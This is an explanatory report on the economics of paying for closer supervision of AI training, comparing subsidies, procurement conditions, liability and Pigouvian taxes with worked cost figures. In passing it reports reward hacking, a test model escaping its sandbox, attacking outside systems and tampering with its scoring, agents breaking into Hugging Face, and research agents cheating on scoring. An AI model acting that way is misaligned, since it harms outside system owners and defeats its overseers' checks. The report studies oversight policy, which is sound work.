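# Subsidies, procurement conditions and liability pricing as incentives for costly AI oversight

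## Why might developers supervise AI training less than society would want?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. During training, people and other models check the model's behaviour and correct it. This supervision takes labour, computing power ("compute") and time, and a developer can choose how much of it to do. Costly oversight is supervision that takes more labour, compute or time than the least demanding method that yields a saleable model. The developer bears all of this extra burden, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders whom the model's accidents would otherwise harm. Governments and insurers can make the extra supervision more worthwhile for the developer without requiring it. Whether they have reason to depends on how far developers, left alone, fall short of the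 supervision society would want.

### How developers train and supervise a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't (reinforcement learning). The reward may come from human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but a great deal of labour, although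 artificially generated data is starting to reduce this.

Most supervision happens in post-training. Human raters compare a model's answers, specialists review the ones that ordinary raters cannot judge, and models critique other models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that Constitutional AI partly replaces human judgement with a model that grades outputs against principles written by developers. Supervisors can also check each step of a model's reasoning, which in mathematics can work better than checking only the final answer.

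A less familiar part of supervision is checking the training tasks themselves. For reinforcement learning, developers build "environments", or practice tasks with a scoring rule. A badly built environment can teach a model to earn the score without doing the work, a fault known as reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on one model in February 2026 after staff saw signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing environments faster than its automated review and the people who ruled on flagged cases could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for defects and put the flagged ones back only after repair.

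To test what happens without such checks, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known flaws. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox (the sealed computing environment meant to contain it) and attack outside systems, and it would also tamper with its own scoring. The company's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training explains every failure. Still, the result suggests that neglecting this tedious quality control could contribute to accidents that hurt people outside the company.

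Supervision costs more as tasks get harder. A program can check arithmetic for almost nothing, but judging a research plan may take an expert many hours, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human review scales badly when a system works faster than people can read. Machine-generated ratings are cheaper but can be brittle, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Research on "scalable oversight" studies how to supervise AI reliably with limited human effort, including systems that outperform their supervisors. One proposal has two models argue opposite sides while a person judges. Another breaks a hard judgement into parts that people can check and then combines the results, though *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether this works for research tasks without clear right answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate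 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. For now, a developer that wants closer supervision of difficult work probably has to buy more expert time and compute, and wait longer.

### Harm to third parties, and an invented case

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in deciding on the activity that caused it. Pollution is the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes many potential harms from AI as externalities too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to firms that deploy AI agents without verifying them, because these firms keep the gains but are not charged for the risk.

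Some AI accidents hurt the developer's own customers, as when a chatbot gives bad advice, but others hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. A misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic suspects that flaws in training tasks also contributed. The owners of the computer systems had no say in how Anthropic trained or tested its models.

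A developer that bears only part of the losses its model causes may reject supervision that would be worth the cost to society. Suppose, using invented numbers, that closer supervision costs a developer $60 million a year in staff, compute and delay, and that it lowers the yearly chance of the developer's model causing a $10 billion loss to other people from 2% to 1%. (For scale, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.) The expected loss, meaning the probability times the size, falls from $200 million a year to $100 million, so spending $60 million prevents $100 million of expected loss. But the developer expects to bear only 30% of any such loss, so it declines to spend $60 million to save itself $30 million.

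| Per year | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of closer supervision | $60 million | $60 million |
| Expected loss avoided | $100 million | $30 million |
| Net result | Gain of $40 million | Loss of $30 million |

An incentive must supply the missing $30 million. More generally, suppose supervision costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, and the developer bears a share *s* of the loss *L* from an accident. Society gains whenever *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, but the developer gains only when *s* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. In this case, the developer would have to bear more than 60% of the loss.

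Real supervision comes in degrees, so the yes-or-no choice here is a simplification. Economists define the efficient level of care as the point where spending one more dollar on precaution brings society exactly one dollar of benefit. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses this standard throughout his analysis of the AI industry. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for a larger role for insurers, but much of his diagnosis rests on older research about accidents and competition.

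### Other reasons for under-supply

A developer that finds a better way to supervise training pays for all the research, but competitors can then copy the method by reading the paper or hiring the people who wrote it. For example, Anthropic published the findings of its experiment with the 80 flawed environments, and they are as useful to its rivals as to anyone. Trout thinks this problem is worst for exploratory research. Companies have extensively refined established methods, such as training on human ratings, without outside help. The argument also applies much less to the everyday use of methods than to their invention, because a developer that vets its own environments doesn't make a rival's model safer.

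Developers may also supervise less because oversight slows them down. If a competitor releases a better model during a month-long pause for review, the developer loses more than the reviewers' wages. Several frontier developers are start-ups that have promised investors very fast growth, and Trout argues that falling behind looks like a more immediate threat to them than a rare accident. He points to press reports of rushed safety tests, to OpenAI's decision to disband its team studying how to control future superhuman systems, and to a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey measured opinion rather than spending and companies close teams for many reasons.

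Buyers can't see how closely a developer supervised training. Consumers can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, but a business that wants to run much of its work on a model has far less information, because the failures that matter most to it may be rare and may depend on how it deploys the system. In the economic models that Trout reviews, the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the seller's care tends to fall below the efficient level. Customers also judge the industry as a whole, which tempts each company to free-ride on the caution of the others. The backlash after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident hit the entire American nuclear industry, including operators who had done nothing wrong.

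Better-informed buyers would not fully solve the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot makes a mistake, and safety training by the provider helps all of them. However, the provider negotiates its fee with each agency separately and captures only part of the gain. When the agencies pay flat subscription fees and also do some safety training of their own, the provider invests as though the benefit were only a fraction φ of its true size, where φ is its bargaining power, from 0 to 1. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but they cannot arrange this through one-to-one bargaining.

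Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes, and its main version assumes that the provider bears no liability. It therefore suggests that supervision falls short even for the developer's own customers, without counting harm to outsiders.

### What already rewards some care

Competition also encourages investment in safety. In Tsoy's model, the downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because lower accident costs help each firm take business from the others. Developers face similar pressure to reduce frequent, visible failures. A company that stopped chatbots from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, and Trout concludes that fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing such failures. This pressure probably extends at least partly to reward hacking, because a coding model that cheats to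 pass a test is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

Reputation and the fear of an accident also matter. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a risky release could damage users' trust, and that this might eventually outweigh the short-term pressure to cut corners. Events in 2026 lend this some support. OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Forlini, 2026). It also kept a significant number of workloads on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its own incidents.

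Anthropic's earlier freeze is the better evidence, because it came in April, before the July disclosures, and the company still lost about a month of changes to its training environments. The later pauses mainly show that developers react after something goes wrong publicly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees either company will give itself enough time before moving forward. The market also rewards care least where the stakes are highest, because a precaution against a disaster that may never happen attracts few customers in the short term.

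It is unclear how much these private rewards are worth. Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking when the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. The invented case leaves these rewards out. If closer supervision also brought the developer $10 million a year in extra sales, the gap would shrink to $20 million. If it brought in more than $30 million, a subsidy would pay for supervision the developer would have done anyway.

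### Incentives and mandates

Three families of instrument could close the gap:

- **Subsidies** reduce what supervision costs the developer, through grants, tax credits or computing power that the government pays for. In the invented case, support worth slightly more than $30 million a year would make closer supervision worthwhile.
- **Procurement conditions** make supervision a requirement for winning or keeping a government contract. The condition works if the contract brings the developer more than $30 million a year in profit that it could not earn elsewhere.
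- **Liability pricing** makes a developer's expected legal or insurance costs depend on how risky its practices are. If the developer expected to bear 60% of a loss and not 30%, closer supervision would save it $60 million and cover its own cost.

A mandate sets a level of supervision that developers are legally required to meet. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Under an incentive, a developer may lawfully supervise less, but it then forgoes the grant or contract, or bears the higher liability cost.

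That freedom matters because the developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. Trout suspects that the company most willing to race ahead also underestimates rare disasters the most. Suppose the developer in the invented case believed that closer supervision would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points, when the true figure is 1 point. It would expect to save $3 million, so the incentive would have to supply $57 million before it agreed to the extra supervision.

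## What does closer supervision cost a developer?

The invented case assumes that closer supervision costs $60 million a year. Besides labour, compute and time, that figure can include lost sales, if supervision leaves customers with a less useful model. As a formula, the yearly cost *c* is

*c* = *h* × *w* + *k* + *t* × *v* + *q*

where *h* is the hours of expert labour, *w* the hourly wage, *k* the price of the extra compute, *t* the days of delay, *v* the value of a day to the developer, and *q* the value lost through weaker performance. Each term counts only what the developer spends or loses beyond the cheapest method that yields a saleable model. AI researchers call such a sacrifice for safety an "alignment tax". The last term can be negative, because supervision sometimes improves the product.

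### A worked example

Suppose a developer buys 40,000 hours of expert time a year, or about 20 full-time people, at $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The developer also has other models monitor 8 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or roughly 10,000 chips running for a month. Monitoring adds 20% to that computation, in line with an estimate in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Suppose also that an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $6.88, the figure in *ComputeWise* (2026), a paper on computing time that AI research agents waste. A company that buys chips in bulk probably pays less.

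The remaining assumptions are invented. Reviews delay the developer's releases by a total of ten days a year, and each day of delay costs it $4 million in profit. The developer also loses $3 million in sales because the finished model refuses some harmless requests.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | 40,000 hours × $150 | $6 million |
| Extra compute | 20% of 8 million chip-hours × $6.88 | $11 million |
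| Delay | 10 days × $4 million | $40 million |
| Weaker performance | Assumed | $3 million |
| Total | | $60 million |

Delay makes up two thirds of the total, but that share depends heavily on how much a day of delay costs. A day of delay costs less than a day's revenue because the developer keeps selling its existing models. The cost is the profit that arrives later or goes to a faster rival. If a day of delay cost less than about $1.1 million, compute would be the largest item. Compute would also cost as much as delay if the developer monitored 29 million chip-hours instead of 8 million. Checks that run alongside training may cause no delay.

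A developer can also spend more on reviewers to save on delays. At these prices, a day of delay costs as much as 27,000 hours of expert time, so a company whose training runs wait for reviewers should hire more, if it can find them. Anthropic's reviewers had fallen behind before its April freeze. But more hours don't guarantee good judgement. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

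### Labour and compute

The $150 rate is only a rough guide to the price of expert feedback. Chen and colleagues paid it to people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each spent up to eight hours designing a training method, which is different work from grading a model's answers. Ordinary raters presumably cost less, and a leading specialist in medicine or mathematics could cost much more.

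OpenAI's 20% is a better-grounded figure, but it describes one kind of oversight. In the company's monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The larger, more expensive models therefore process only a fraction of the traffic. OpenAI measures the overhead relative to the inference compute it monitors (the computation a model uses to produce its outputs), and warns that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. If monitored inference made up a quarter of a developer's computing, the monitoring would add 5% to the total.

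Critique, debate and step-by-step grading could cost far more per answer. In a hypothetical three-round debate where two models each write as much per round as the original answer contained, the debaters would produce six times the original text, an overhead of about 600% before judging. The developer could reduce this to 20% by debating only one answer in thirty and using cheaper checks for the rest. Real overheads would depend on the size of the models and the length of their arguments.

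Developers also pay for computing when supervision fails. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing alone to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Even the lower figure would pay for about 27,000 hours of expert review at $150 an hour.

### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure for either.

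At the invented $4 million a day, a two-week release delay would cost $56 million, almost as much as a year of closer supervision in the example. The real cost could be well above or below that. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, so OpenAI did not lose two weeks of the entire company's output. It also gave safety and alignment workloads priority when it moved work to the more secure systems.

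Much of the pause went to security engineering. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test environments and cut risky workloads off from the internet, which contains a misbehaving model but doesn't correct it. The wider monitoring is the part that counts as supervision. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools. Adding the missing coverage to work already under way probably caused more delay than building it in from the start would have.

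Some delay will recur. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The yearly cost therefore depends on how often the system raises alarms that staff cannot dismiss in that time. A more accurate monitor could save money even if it used more compute.

Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August after the summer pause, but some higher-risk environments remained on hold until someone could review them manually. During the pause, the company built a classifier to detect escape attempts, and had to design it so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it.

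Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, in an effort that began in early April. Some researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning for safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent 500 hours on the effort at $150 an hour, the labour cost about $11 million. Postponing the features may have cost more. This was mainly a security programme, so it is weak evidence of the price of supervising training, but it shows that a developer may have to take scarce staff away from products when hiring would be too slow.

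### Does closer supervision make a model worse?

Training a model to avoid one fault can damage its other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested for this when they compared ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, but for three of these, no idea both passed this test and improved the model on every safety benchmark.

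The best methods that AI agents found passed the test for all ten faults. So the performance loss is often avoidable, but avoiding it may take many attempts. The test could also miss a small loss, and it did not cover skills such as coding, on which a commercial model's sales may depend.

Safeguards that supervise a model in use can also annoy customers. OpenAI expected the protections on its Astra model to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI credits "more careful and consistent grading" during training, among other changes, with making Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. It also found Astra more capable than its predecessor at cybersecurity. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the two models differ in many ways, so the results can't isolate how better grading affected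 performance.

### What developers say they spend

The 2026 posts by OpenAI and Anthropic describe delays, staff transfers and one compute overhead, but give no total safety budget. OpenAI made the best-known numerical commitment in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), when it promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Commentators often add that the company gave its safety team only 1% to 2%.

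OpenAI itself pledged 20% of its computing power, though not strictly to one team. It called its new Superalignment team its main research bet and expected many other teams to contribute. Ten months later, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

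Kahn's article mentions "1% or 2%" only as a hypothetical. One source complained that nobody had explained the compute schedule, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The claim that the team actually received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, comes from Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) repeats the number without these qualifications.

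The evidence that OpenAI fell short is fairly strong, since several insiders agreed, but the exact percentage is less certain. Even full delivery would have meant less than it seemed to, because the pledge covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew fourfold, the same chips would be 5% of it. The compute would also have gone to research on new methods of supervision, which is a separate expense from closely supervising the next model.

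### Cheaper supervision

Some of that research is becoming much cheaper. Chen and colleagues built "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that look for ways to make a model behave as intended. Five agents work on one fault at the same time. Each reads earlier research, proposes a method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sends it to a separate program for scoring. The agents share their results and repeat the process for up to 48 hours. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

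The $4 an hour excludes the chips the agents use to train their models. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Chips for about 150 half-hour training attempts would add some $500 at the price in *ComputeWise*, and scoring and monitoring would cost extra. One human researcher working the full eight hours would cost $1,200 and produce about one idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance.

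A second experiment came closer to commercial practice. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the audit covered just the ten faults they studied, that the early version had already received some alignment training, and that they did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

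An April 2026 experiment gives another reason for caution. Agents worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full potential. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that the agents closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including the cost of training models. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production.

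Agents need supervision too. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The agents also need a reliable way to score success, which the hardest tasks, such as judging a long research plan, lack. Faults that emerge only after days of autonomous work would require long test runs, which would slow the search.

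In the worked example, even if expert labour were free, the yearly cost would fall only from $60 million to $54 million. Automation would save much more if it also shortened the wait, since halving the delay would save $20 million.

### Supervision that pays for itself

Arbel, a law professor who favours rewards for safety, argues that safety can sell. His example is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, let competitors use the design, and became one of the best-known car brands. But he also notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Unlike a seat belt, the supervision of a model is hidden from its buyers.

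Supervision benefits a developer more directly when it saves work. Anthropic lost only three days of training to the reward hacking it caught in February. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, it had not detected reward hacking until late in training, when going back to an earlier version would have meant discarding much more training. Repairing broken practice tasks may also make a model better at the work customers pay for.

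Such benefits lower *q* or *t* in the formula. In the invented case, closer supervision would pay for itself only if its net cost fell to $30 million, the amount the developer expects to save in accident losses. With labour, compute and delay costs unchanged, the $3 million loss from weaker performance would have to become a $27 million gain.

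## Should government tax the risk or subsidise the safeguard?

In the invented case, closer supervision costs a developer $60 million a year and saves it only $30 million in accident losses. A government could change that calculation by charging the developer for the risk it imposes on others, or by paying for part of the supervision. Under simple assumptions, both policies lead to the same amount of supervision, but they differ in who pays, which companies stay in business and how much the government needs to know.

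### Pigou's argument

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that taxes could correct externalities such as factory smoke. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a company can continue the activity and pay the tax as long as doing so remains profitable.

Supervision is at its efficient level when the last dollar spent on it prevents one dollar of expected harm to anyone. In symbols, suppose a developer spends *x* a year on supervision, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes a loss *L*. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, so the developer should keep spending until

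−*p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1

where −*p*′(*x*) is the fall in probability that one more dollar buys. A developer that bears only a share *s* of the loss stops when −*s* × *p*′(*x*) × *L* = 1. If *s* is 30%, it stops while another dollar would still prevent $3.33 of harm.

To see this in the invented case, split the $60 million into three steps of $20 million and add a possible fourth.

| Step | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Developer's 30% share |
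|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| Second | $20 million | $30 million | $9 million |
| Third | $20 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| Fourth | $20 million | $10 million | $3 million |

Society gains from the first two steps, breaks even on the third and loses on the fourth. Without government intervention, the developer takes none of them.

### The same supervision, two different bills

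Without closer supervision, the expected loss is $200 million a year, and the developer ignores 70% of it, so it would pay a Pigouvian tax of $140 million. With closer supervision, the expected loss falls to $100 million and the tax to $70 million. Closer supervision therefore saves the developer $70 million in tax and $30 million in its own accident losses, more than the $60 million it costs.

A subsidy of just over $30 million, say $31 million, produces the same choice if the government pays it only for the full three steps.

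| Developer's yearly costs | No policy | Tax, no closer supervision | Tax, closer supervision | Subsidy, closer supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision | $0 | $0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Own share of expected loss | $60 million | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Tax (or subsidy) | $0 | $140 million | $70 million | −$31 million |
| Total | $60 million | $200 million | $160 million | $59 million |

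The developer is $101 million a year better off under the subsidy than under the tax, and the government is worse off by the same amount. The tax revenue could pay for public oversight. Faivre and Cen report that the US budget for 2026 allotted up to $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing. In the invented case, the tax on one developer would raise seven times that amount.

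The government can keep the subsidy to $31 million only if it knows what the supervision costs and how much the developer would save by it. If it paid a fixed percentage of the cost, it would have to pay 70%, or $42 million, because the developer gains only $6 million from the third step. At 50%, each step would cost the developer $10 million, so it would take only the first. A subsidy that matched the tax, at 70 cents for every dollar of expected loss avoided, would cost $70 million.

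### Which developers stay in business?

Suppose a weaker developer earns $120 million a year before paying for accidents or closer supervision. Closer supervision would cost $60 million a year and still leave $100 million in expected annual losses, for a total cost to society of $160 million. The developer would lose $40 million a year under the tax and close, but under the subsidy it would make $61 million a year and stay in business.

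If customers pay roughly what the model is worth to them, society is better off when this developer closes. That is a big assumption, since users may get far more from a model than they pay for it. Outsiders may also learn from the developer's research. A tax that charged for the harm and ignored these benefits could close a company worth keeping. A strict mandate can do the same. In Tsoy's model, high minimum safety standards cut profits and may drive the model provider out of the market.

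Economists have debated this difference for decades in relation to pollution. Spulber showed that charges on pollution lead to the socially optimal number of firms, confirming an earlier claim by William Baumol and Wallace Oates. Kohn explains that subsidies for cutting pollution match a tax in the short run but later attract too many firms, so total emissions can end up higher than with no subsidy. Fullerton and Mohr find a similar danger even without new firms, because a subsidy alone increases production.

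Spulber's result may only partly apply to AI, because it concerns small polluters in a competitive industry, and frontier developers are few and large. In the invented case, supervision halves each developer's risk, so total risk would rise only if the number of developers more than doubled. A $31 million subsidy leaves a developer $1 million better off than no policy, which would attract no new developers. Even a $70 million subsidy, which leaves a developer $40 million better off, is probably too small to attract many. Subsidies are more likely to raise total risk by leading existing developers to train more models.

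Some people consider it an advantage that subsidies keep developers in business. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". They worry that the United States will reject anything that seems to hold back its companies. If a tax drove training abroad, the risk might move with it. Kay (2025), in *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy*, shows that the conditions that push polluters abroad make carbon taxes less effective and clean subsidies more effective, so the best policy combines the two. Strategic competition between developers further complicates both instruments.

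### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose five developers each accept $31 million for closer supervision, but two had already planned it because their customers value it. The government spends $155 million to change the behaviour of three companies, or about $52 million each.

The money paid to the other two moves from taxpayers to shareholders, so it isn't a pure loss to society. But collecting taxes discourages some work and investment. If that costs the economy 30 cents for every dollar collected (another invented figure), each $31 million payment costs it $9.3 million. Each developer that changes its behaviour benefits society by $40 million. The subsidy would therefore be worthwhile as long as about one recipient in four changed its behaviour, even though taxpayers would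 also be paying the other three.

Government can avoid paying for existing spending by rewarding only increases. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit for AI security research that would require a company to spend more than in the previous year. But a company that spent little last year can qualify with little spending, and one that expects the credit next year has a reason to hold back now. A growing company may also qualify without devoting a larger share of its budget to safety.

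Subsidies for reducing risk can reward developers even more for starting out with a high risk. At 70 cents per dollar of expected loss avoided, a reckless developer that cut its yearly accident risk from 4% to 1% would collect $210 million. A careful developer whose risk was always 1% would get nothing. Under the tax, the reckless developer would pay $280 million until it improved, and the careful one would pay $70 million.

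### When nobody knows the costs

So far the government has known what supervision costs. The classic analysis of what to do when it doesn't dates from 1974. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared a regulator that sets a price and lets firms choose how much to produce with one that orders a quantity. With full information, each can achieve exactly the same result. With uncertain costs, neither gets it exactly right, and the question is which comes closer. If marginal costs and benefits are straight lines, the expected advantage of the price is

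σ² × (*C*″ + *B*″) / (2 × *C*″²)

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about marginal cost, *C*″ is how steeply marginal cost rises, and *B*″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because returns diminish. The price does better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the order does better if it is flatter. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it hurts both instruments equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

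Weitzman illustrates the case for setting quantities rather than prices with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government does better to order that number than to offer a price per flight and let airlines decide how many to supply, because too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. This is true even though some flights will cost more than others.

Some kinds of oversight may do little good unless they are complete. If a model could escape through any training run without a monitor, monitoring 90% of runs might leave most of the danger in place, while monitoring the rest would cost about as much per run. A requirement to monitor every run would then work better than a payment for each monitored run. For expert review, a price may work better. Each extra hour probably brings gradually less benefit, and experts quickly become expensive when every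 developer wants them, so it helps to let each company adjust how much review it buys as it learns the costs and benefits.

Weitzman also notes that regulators sometimes can't measure an outcome continuously but can cheaply check whether a company has passed some threshold. His example is open-pit mining, where it is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to enforce the use of cleaner technology. Similarly, an inspector could more easily confirm that a monitor runs on every job than estimate how much safer it makes the model.

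A separate problem is that the optimistic developer described earlier expects only a tenth of the true benefit from closer supervision. If it had to pay the full $10 billion after an accident, as under the strictest liability law, it would expect supervision to save it $10 million and would not adopt it. If the government instead charged a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the risk, supervision would cut the developer's tax by $70 million whatever the developer believed. Together with the $3 million the developer expects to save on its own accident losses, that is enough to make supervision worthwhile.

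Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about charging developers after harm occurs but are less hopeful about charging them in advance. In their model, a developer can first release an algorithm to a limited group and later decide whether to release it to everyone. The ideal tax must correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe, and the developer can lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic. A rule that lets the regulator set the size of the first test and then approve or withdraw the algorithm works better. However, the model assumes that society's beliefs about risk are the right ones, and it covers the release of algorithms, not the supervision of their training.

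### What should the government tax?

Fullerton (2001) stresses that a Pigouvian tax on pollution falls on the pollutant itself, not on the factory's output. Inspectors can't measure a 1% chance of disaster the way they measure sulphur in a chimney, so a tax on AI risk has to charge for something else. Faivre and Cen suggest that this tax base should be observable, track the harm and be something the taxpayer can still reduce.

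**Compute** is the easiest tax base to observe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data centres' electricity use, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company performs as possible bases. But a flat tax on compute also taxes the compute used for supervision. In the previous section's example, monitoring added $11 million to a computing bill of about $55 million for reinforcement learning. A 25% tax would cost the developer about $13.8 million on the training and another $2.8 million on the monitoring. This would raise the cost of closer supervision from $60 million to almost $63 million, giving the developer less reason to choose it.

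*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the same problem formally, with developers buying compute and dividing it between performance and safety. The government could exempt the compute used for safety, but this would remove only the extra $2.8 million and leave the original $30 million gap. It would also give developers a reason to relabel ordinary training as supervision.

A tax on tokens or model calls would leave training almost entirely untaxed. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, by thezvi, discusses Brian Slesinsky's idea of a small tax on each call to discourage people from running language models in a loop. A customer who had one model check another's answers would pay the tax twice. Faivre and Cen write that a tax on any form of training could discourage beneficial post-training by companies that adapt someone else's model.

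A tax on **capability** would track the danger more closely. In a comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, Lester argued that the first company to train a more powerful model adds more risk than the companies that later match it, whereas each motorist's carbon emissions add equally to the damage. This favours taxing the leaders. But a tax based on test scores would be the same for two equally capable models, however closely their developers had supervised them. It could even penalise supervision, because repairing faulty practice tasks may make a model more capable and so raise the tax.

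Charging for **incidents** has the advantage of relying on events that have actually happened. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks when their systems cause smaller, related harms. But serious accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a developer's care. A developer with a 2% yearly risk of an accident has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 90% for a developer with a 1% risk. Near misses are more common, but a charge on them would penalise companies for monitoring closely and reporting what they find.

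**Assessed risk** is the base the invented case assumed. An assessor examines the developer's models and practices and estimates the chance of an accident, so the tax falls when supervision improves. This is the hardest base to administer. If the assessor couldn't tell the two levels of supervision apart and estimated a 1.5% chance of an accident for both, the tax would be $105 million either way and would not reward better supervision. Test results may not help much, because some safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, as Arbel points out.

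| Tax base | Change in the tax bill with closer supervision |
|---|---|
| Compute, taxed at 25% | Rises by $2.8 million |
| Capability, from test scores | No change, or a rise if the model improves |
| Incidents, charged at 70% of the loss | Falls by $70 million on average, but most years bring no bill at all |
| Assessed risk, charged at 70% of expected loss | Falls by $70 million |

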